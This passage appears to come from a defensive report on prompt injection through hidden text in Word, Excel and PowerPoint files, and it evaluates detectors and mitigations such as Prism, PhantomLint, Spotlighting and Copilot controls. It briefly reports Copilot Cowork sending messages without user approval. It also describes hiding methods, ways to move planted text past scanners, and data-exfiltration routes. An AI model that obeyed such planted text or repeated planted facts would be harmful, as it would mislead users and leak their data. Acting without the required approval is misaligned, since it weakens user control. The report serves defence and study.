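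Conferences have also used hidden text as a test. According to The Transmitter (2026), hidden prompts in submissions to ICML 2026 caught hundreds of reviewers misusing language models. The organisers of NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also used hidden prompts but declined to give details because this would make them less effective. Critics object that conferences shouldn't treat reviewers as suspects. Auer, a NeurIPS reviewer, sometimes converts PDFs to Word, which makes some of the prompts visible. He told The Transmitter that he initially rejected the first paper he reviewed because of them, so these tests can hurt authors who had nothing to do with them.

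Teachers turn to hidden text partly because the alternatives are poor. Aiersilan (2026) writes in *Detecting Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste in Homework* that software for recognising AI-written text is unreliable and has penalised people whose first language isn't English. In The Renegade Coder's *Experimenting With Hidden Prompts on Exams*, a teacher describes trying hidden prompts in take-home exams. A hidden prompt might ask for an unrelated detail, such as a mention of a pineapple in an essay on the French Revolution. If a student uploads the exam file to a chatbot and submits the answer without reading it, that detail may appear in the essay.

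A line of white text hidden in an assignment catches only careless AI users. Pasting the assignment into a chat window usually shows the line in ordinary type, and a student who reads the AI's answer can delete the odd detail. The line can also catch an honest student. A blind student's screen reader may read it aloud as part of the assignment, and the student may follow it. A strange detail in an essay gives a teacher a reason to ask how the student wrote it, but it doesn't prove that the student used AI.

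## Checks and defences, and what each one misses

Office includes a tool that searches a file for hidden content, so users can check a suspicious document before giving it to an assistant. Developers can change what text the extractor passes to the model, and vendors can limit what the model does with that text. All of these measures leave gaps, and the ones that look for instructions don't stop planted facts.

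### What Document Inspector finds

Document Inspector searches a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file for hidden data and offers to delete it. Microsoft describes it as a way for authors to clean a file before sharing it, but a recipient can use it too. The user saves a copy, chooses File > Info > Check for Issues > Inspect Document, ticks the kinds of content to look for, and clicks Inspect.

The table compares Microsoft's description of the tool with the main hiding places in each format. "Not listed" means that Microsoft names no inspector for that content:

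| Hiding place | Word | PowerPoint |
|---|---|---|
| Text with the Hidden font setting | found | no such setting |
| Comments | found | found |
| Tracked changes | found | no such feature |
| Objects formatted as invisible | found | found |
| Custom XML | found | found |
| Speaker notes | no such feature | text found, but the tool can't remove pictures |
| Boxes off the page or slide | not listed | found, unless animated |
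| White text on a white background | missed | not listed |
| Objects covered by other objects | missed | missed |
| Picture descriptions | not listed | not listed |
| Hidden slides | no such feature | not listed |

A file can therefore pass the inspection and still contain a false claim in white text or in a picture's description.

The tool deletes by category. A user who wants to delete one unused first-page header has to remove all headers, footers and watermarks, including the version number and effective date that readers need. Microsoft warns that Undo may not restore the deleted content, so it recommends working on a copy. For a recipient, the tool is more useful as a detector. If it reports hidden text, the recipient can turn on Word's display of hidden text to read it.

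Document Inspector might also fix stale content controls, where Word shows one value and the file's body stores another. It can remove the link between a control and its data, and Microsoft says it then converts the last value to ordinary text. Word refreshes a control when it opens the file, so the value left behind should be the one shown on the page. Neither Li nor Liu and colleagues tested this.

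According to Microsoft's *Use the Document Inspector*, developers can add their own inspectors, so a company could write one that reports white text or unusually long picture descriptions. Microsoft doesn't support automatic removal for signed or protected documents, so someone who finds hidden text in a signed contract would do better to ask the sender for a clean copy.

Someone also has to start the inspection. Copilot may draw on a file in OneDrive that nobody has ever inspected.

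### Ordinary files contain hidden text too

A company could have a program look for hidden constructions in every incoming file and warn about each one. Most of these warnings would concern innocent documents, because the constructions are part of normal Office use:

| Construction | Share of ordinary files | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker notes | 71% of 312 presentations | Li |
| Text outside the slide | 5% of 312 presentations | Li |
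| Hidden slide | 1% of 312 presentations | Li |
| Hidden text in Word | 7% of 1,000 files | Li |
| Hidden text in Word | under 2% of 2,000 files | Liu and colleagues |
| Picture descriptions, labelled links, compatibility fallbacks | 2.75% to 16.5% of 2,000 Word files, depending on the construction | Liu and colleagues |
| Bound content controls, off-page boxes, table descriptions, unsupported choices | under 2% of 2,000 Word files each | Liu and colleagues |

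Suppose one Word file in 10,000 carries an attack in hidden text. This rate is invented, since neither study measured how often such attacks occur. Among 10,000 files, a scanner for hidden text would flag about 700 at Li's rate, or up to 200 at the rate Liu and colleagues found, and one of those would be the attack. Reading a hidden sentence takes a few seconds, so a security team might accept this workload, though not the far larger one for speaker notes.

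Liu and colleagues found the same division among their 21 constructions. Six never appeared in the ordinary files, ten appeared in under 2%, and five were common. They conclude that a warning is useful only for the sixteen that were rare or absent. A scanner that looked for all 21 would have flagged 748 of their 4,263 Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, or 17.5%.

Attackers can read these figures too. If companies begin to check hidden runs, an attacker can move the same sentence to a picture description, where the presence of text is not evidence of an attack. Some attacks hide no text. On the slide with three visible boxes, for example, the meaning of a clause reverses when an extractor reads the boxes in the wrong order.

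Scanners that flag text extractors skip would do no better, because they would flag more than half of the Word files in Li's sample. Many extractors skip footers, headers and footnotes, and 56% of those files had a footer, 24% had a header and 13% had a footnote.

Liu and colleagues suggest combining lightweight warnings for rare constructions with a closer check of common ones. The closer check would assess whether text fits its role, for example whether a picture's description describes a picture. They leave building and testing this check to future work. Li instead compares the text the model receives with the text a person sees.

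### How Prism rebuilds the reader's view

Li's defence, Prism, replaces the extractor with a program that applies Word's and Excel's display rules. He summarises it in one formula, where *f* is the file and *C(f)* is the text that the model receives:

```
C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))
```

The innermost function runs first. Applied to notice.docx, the example with a hidden garden sentence and a visible footer, the steps should work like this:

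1. `atoms` collects every piece of content, including the library sentence, the garden sentence and the footer.
2. `visible` drops what the default view hides. The garden sentence has `w:vanish`, so it goes. The footer stays because the body refers to it.
3. `display` converts stored values to the form that Office shows. This matters mainly in Excel and changes nothing in notice.docx.
4. `order` arranges the pieces, mostly by following their sequence in the XML.
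5. `serialize` joins them into text.

The model receives the same text a person reads on the page: "The library opens at nine. Closed on Mondays." Prism removes hidden instructions and hidden false claims alike because it doesn't distinguish between them.

The file doesn't always determine what a person sees. For floating text boxes in Word, Prism's rule of thumb is to treat boxes within about six points of each other vertically as one line and order them by horizontal position. An attacker could shift a box by seven points, past that threshold, and a person would still read it as part of the same line.

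For slides and for boxes that Prism can't place, a slower step renders the file in both LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and a vision model transcribes each image. Prism uses the transcripts' order if they agree and reports the passage as ambiguous if they differ. Agreement makes an error less likely but doesn't rule it out, because both programs can make the same mistake.

Li tested this step on eight slides with boxes shifted by about seven points and six ordinary slides with several rows, and it recovered the right order in all fourteen. He also tested twelve slides with overlapping, rotated or cut-off text, which have no single correct order to compare against.

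### How well Prism worked

Li first ran Prism on the documents he had used against the chat assistants, and it reproduced what a reader sees in each one. He then ran it on his 28 additional documents, seven for each of four tricks: hidden text, important facts in headers or footers, misleading number formats in spreadsheets, and hidden prefixes such as "un". Prism recovered the visible content of all 28. Three models had given misleading answers every time with markitdown's output, but they gave none with Prism's.

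The 28 documents vary in wording and subject, but they use only tricks that Prism has rules for. They show that the rules don't depend on particular words, but not how Prism handles a trick that Li didn't think of. In his broader test of marker strings, Prism left out every hidden Word and Excel channel and recovered all ten visible Word channels.

To measure false alarms, Li ran Prism in a second mode, which leaves the existing extractor in place and reports where its output differs from the reader's view. It flagged five of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%:

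| Format | Files tested | Files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Excel | 56 | 0 |
| Word | 54 | 2 |
| PowerPoint | 83 | 3 |

Several of the flagged files did contain a mismatch, such as text outside the slide, so a user might want the warning. Because the sample is small, the true rate for files like these could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%. The files also come from the test collection of Apache POI, a programming library for Office formats, and may not resemble a company's usual documents.

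This second mode suits coding agents, which choose their own tools and can't easily be forced to use one extractor. However, it ignores changes in the order of whole lines to avoid flagging harmless layouts, so it misses a reversed clause if each text box forms a separate line.

Prism's rule-based part took about 0.5 milliseconds per document overall (0.1 for an average Word file and 1.3 for a spreadsheet), while rendering took about 12 seconds. Li estimates how many Word files would need rendering from the 21% in his sample that had a text box or other drawing with text in it. At that rate, 1,000 Word files processed one at a time would take about 42 minutes. Almost every presentation has several text shapes, so 1,000 presentations would take more than three hours.

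### What gets past Prism

PowerPoint is the largest gap. The fast part of Prism doesn't extract the contents of slides, so checking a presentation depends on the slow rendering step. A company that used only the fast part would need another defence for slides.

Very small text is another gap. Li's half-point run got past Prism's rules, and he hasn't tested the rendering step on such text. Text that matches the colour of a background picture raises the same problem, because the file alone doesn't show whether a person could read it.

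Li doesn't describe a step that refreshes data-bound content controls, so anyone building on his design should test one.

Prism also drops picture descriptions, which some users need. It can't reject a visible false statement, because that statement is part of what the reader sees.

All of the evidence for Prism comes from Li, who designed both the attacks and the defence. An independent test by someone trying to bypass Prism would be more informative.

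### PhantomLint

*PhantomLint* is an open-source detector that also compares a file's text with its appearance, but it checks only passages that resemble instructions to a model. It works in three steps:

1. It divides the document into blocks of text and compares each one, a few words at a time, with ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, such as requests for a favourable review. The comparison is by similarity of meaning, so the wording doesn't have to match exactly.
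2. If a block looks suspicious, it makes an image of the small area where the block sits and reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of text into text.
3. If suspicious words are in the block but missing from the image, it reports them as a hidden prompt.

The last step avoids flagging documents that discuss prompts openly, such as a security paper that prints examples. A detector that read only the text would flag all of them.

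The tool found the hidden prompt in all 26 of Murray's test documents, which used methods such as white text, tiny text, covered text and text off the page. It also found one in each of 113 real documents, mostly CVs and research papers. The second result is weaker than it looks because Murray found many of those documents by searching the web for common prompt phrases, some of which closely match the tool's own list. A document with an unusually worded instruction would be missing from the sample and might also escape the tool.

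Among 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, the tool raised three alarms, all false. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.09%, far below Prism's 2.6%, but the two tests used different kinds of file and looked for different things. Murray chose these papers because the organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted submissions, yet the tool found none. Authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

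OCR could also read text that a person wouldn't notice, such as almost-white letters on a white page, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before reading them. A vision model reading a rendered page could pick up the same text, and the hidden text would then count as visible.

PhantomLint accepts only PDFs and web pages, so a user has to convert a Word file to PDF before checking it. The conversion normally drops hidden-font text, so PhantomLint can't detect it, but an assistant that reads the original .docx still receives it. A clean result is reliable only if the assistant gets the same PDF.

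A planted fact such as a false certification doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases, so PhantomLint never checks whether a person could see it. One phrase on the list describes a well-qualified candidate, so the tool could catch some hidden praise in a CV.

The tool took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a 2021 laptop. This is practical for a journal with a few hundred submissions, but a company would struggle to run it on every attachment.

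### Marking and classifying text from outside

Vendors also try to make the model and the product around it more resistant to prompt injection. Microsoft divides these measures into probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The company prefers deterministic defences but says that nobody yet knows how to detect prompt injection with certainty.

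One of the probabilistic measures is *Spotlighting*, which alters text from outside so that the model can tell it from the user's request. It has three versions:

| Version | How "The garden has a pond." might reach the model |
|---|---|
| Random markers around the text | `x7Qd The garden has a pond. x7Qd` |
| A special character between the words | `The^garden^has^a^pond.` |
| The whole text in a simple code | `VGhlIGdhcmRlbiBoYXMgYSBwb25kLg==` |

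One defence alters the document's text, for example by adding markers, and the developer's standing instructions tell the model not to obey anything in the altered text. Random markers are harder for an attacker to imitate than fixed ones. The model may still obey instructions in the document, and the changes can make it worse at tasks such as summarising.

Spotlighting can't help with a planted fact. If a developer applied it to Li's compliance report, the false certification would be marked the same way as the true sentences around it. As instructed, the model would treat it as part of the document and report the certification to the user.

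Prompt Shields, another Microsoft product, is a classifier trained on known injection techniques in several languages. When it detects an attack, the application has to block the text or take some other action. Microsoft says Microsoft 365 Copilot has similar classifiers at several stages. All these classifiers look for text that tries to direct the model, so a planted fact gets past them. A strict classifier could also block useful files, because speaker notes and review comments are full of ordinary requests.

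### Limiting what an injection can do

Microsoft's deterministic measures are meant to prevent damage when an injection succeeds. After Rehberger reported that Copilot could leak data through image URLs, Microsoft blocked that route, then looked for related ones and blocked certain links. Each block works reliably for the route it covers, but the protection depends on finding every route, and Rehberger's later attack used a different one, a font.

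Copilot can read only what its user can read, which limits what a successful injection can steal, but the limit is weak for an executive or administrator with broad access. Companies can reduce what Copilot can reach by restricting access to particular SharePoint sites or by using sensitivity labels, which mark a file as confidential and can keep Copilot from summarising it.

The last measure is user approval. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, for example, but the user has to send it. Microsoft applies the same principle to other actions that change or send out content, though PromptArmor found that Copilot Cowork didn't ask before sending messages to the user's own account.

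None of these defences stops a planted false fact. A user who asks whether a supplier has a security certificate gets a false answer from a file that the user is allowed to read, and no data leaves the company. If the user then asks Copilot to email the answer to a colleague, the approval step shows the text of the email, but the false claim looks as credible there as it did in the original answer.

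Microsoft's newer research follows a similar logic. TaskTracker examines a model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from the user's task. It can miss a planted fact, because a model that repeats one is still doing its task of reporting what the document contains. FIDES controls how information from different sources can flow through an agent. Microsoft has also released over 370,000 prompts from a public contest in which more than 800 people attacked its defences, giving other developers realistic test material.

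### What users can do

The surest way to keep hidden text from a model is to give the model only what a person can see. For a few important pages, a user can upload screenshots instead of the file. A PDF is easier for longer documents, although white and tiny text remain in it. Exporting only the slides of a presentation to PDF leaves out the speaker notes.

The assistant sometimes needs the original file, for example to edit it. Smith, in *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, recommends running Document Inspector on a copy, then selecting all the text and setting its colour to Automatic, which turns white text black. Setting a normal font size would also reveal tiny text. Selecting everything in Word covers only the body, so the user has to repeat the formatting changes in headers, footnotes and text boxes.

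In PowerPoint, a user can open the notes pane and the Selection Pane, and zoom out to see the area around each slide. Picture descriptions need to be checked separately in both Word and PowerPoint. These checks take several minutes for a long file, so they make sense for a contract or a tender but not for every attachment.

Reviewing the answer often takes less time than inspecting the file. Smith suggests comparing names, dates, totals, conclusions and links with the source, and using Word's comparison tools for edited documents. A claim the user can't find on the page strongly suggests hidden or stale text. This check won't reveal a fact the assistant left out, such as the pump's pressure limit, so the user should search the document itself for safety limits and contract exceptions.

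### What administrators and developers can do

Copilot can use files that the user didn't choose, so administrators should control where it searches. Smith advises keeping approved source material apart from incoming files. Microsoft's Restricted SharePoint Search can limit the sites that Copilot draws on, so a company could leave the site for incoming files off the list of allowed sites.

Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a new rule that stops Copilot from using email from outside the company. The rule is in preview, and Microsoft plans general availability for late January 2027. It also covers messages that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so Copilot may answer the same question differently afterwards. It treats every domain the company hasn't registered as external, including those of sister companies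 with their own Microsoft 365 accounts. Because outside email often contains information that staff need, the article suggests applying the rule only to likely targets such as executives.

This rule covers email, so it probably won't stop Copilot from reading a Word file that someone has saved from a message to OneDrive.

Microsoft also filters email before it arrives. It says Defender for Office 365, its email security service, now quarantines messages it identifies as prompt injection, treating them as high-confidence phishing. The feature is on by default for eligible customers. Staff can report false positives and allow exceptions.

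For files already inside the company, security staff can search Microsoft Defender's records for Copilot sessions in which a classifier detected an injection from a SharePoint file. Microsoft says the record refers to the file, so staff can find it and see who else has used it. This search requires Defender for Cloud Apps with the Office connector turned on. Planted facts won't appear in these records, because the classifier looks for instructions.

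Developers who choose their own extractor have more control than administrators. They can drop hidden runs, label notes and comments by source, and apply the checks on position and visibility that most extraction tools leave out. Liu and colleagues recommend treating a change of extractor as a security decision. Their test files can serve as a regression test after every upgrade, to show whether the model's input has changed. Such a test would have caught the change in how pandoc handles off-page text boxes.

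If someone has already used a suspicious file, Smith advises pausing sharing of the file and every document Copilot made from it. The user should keep all versions and record which prompt and sources produced each document, so that an administrator can look for other copies. Smith also recommends restoring a known good version, because deleting only the suspicious line would leave any altered figures in place.
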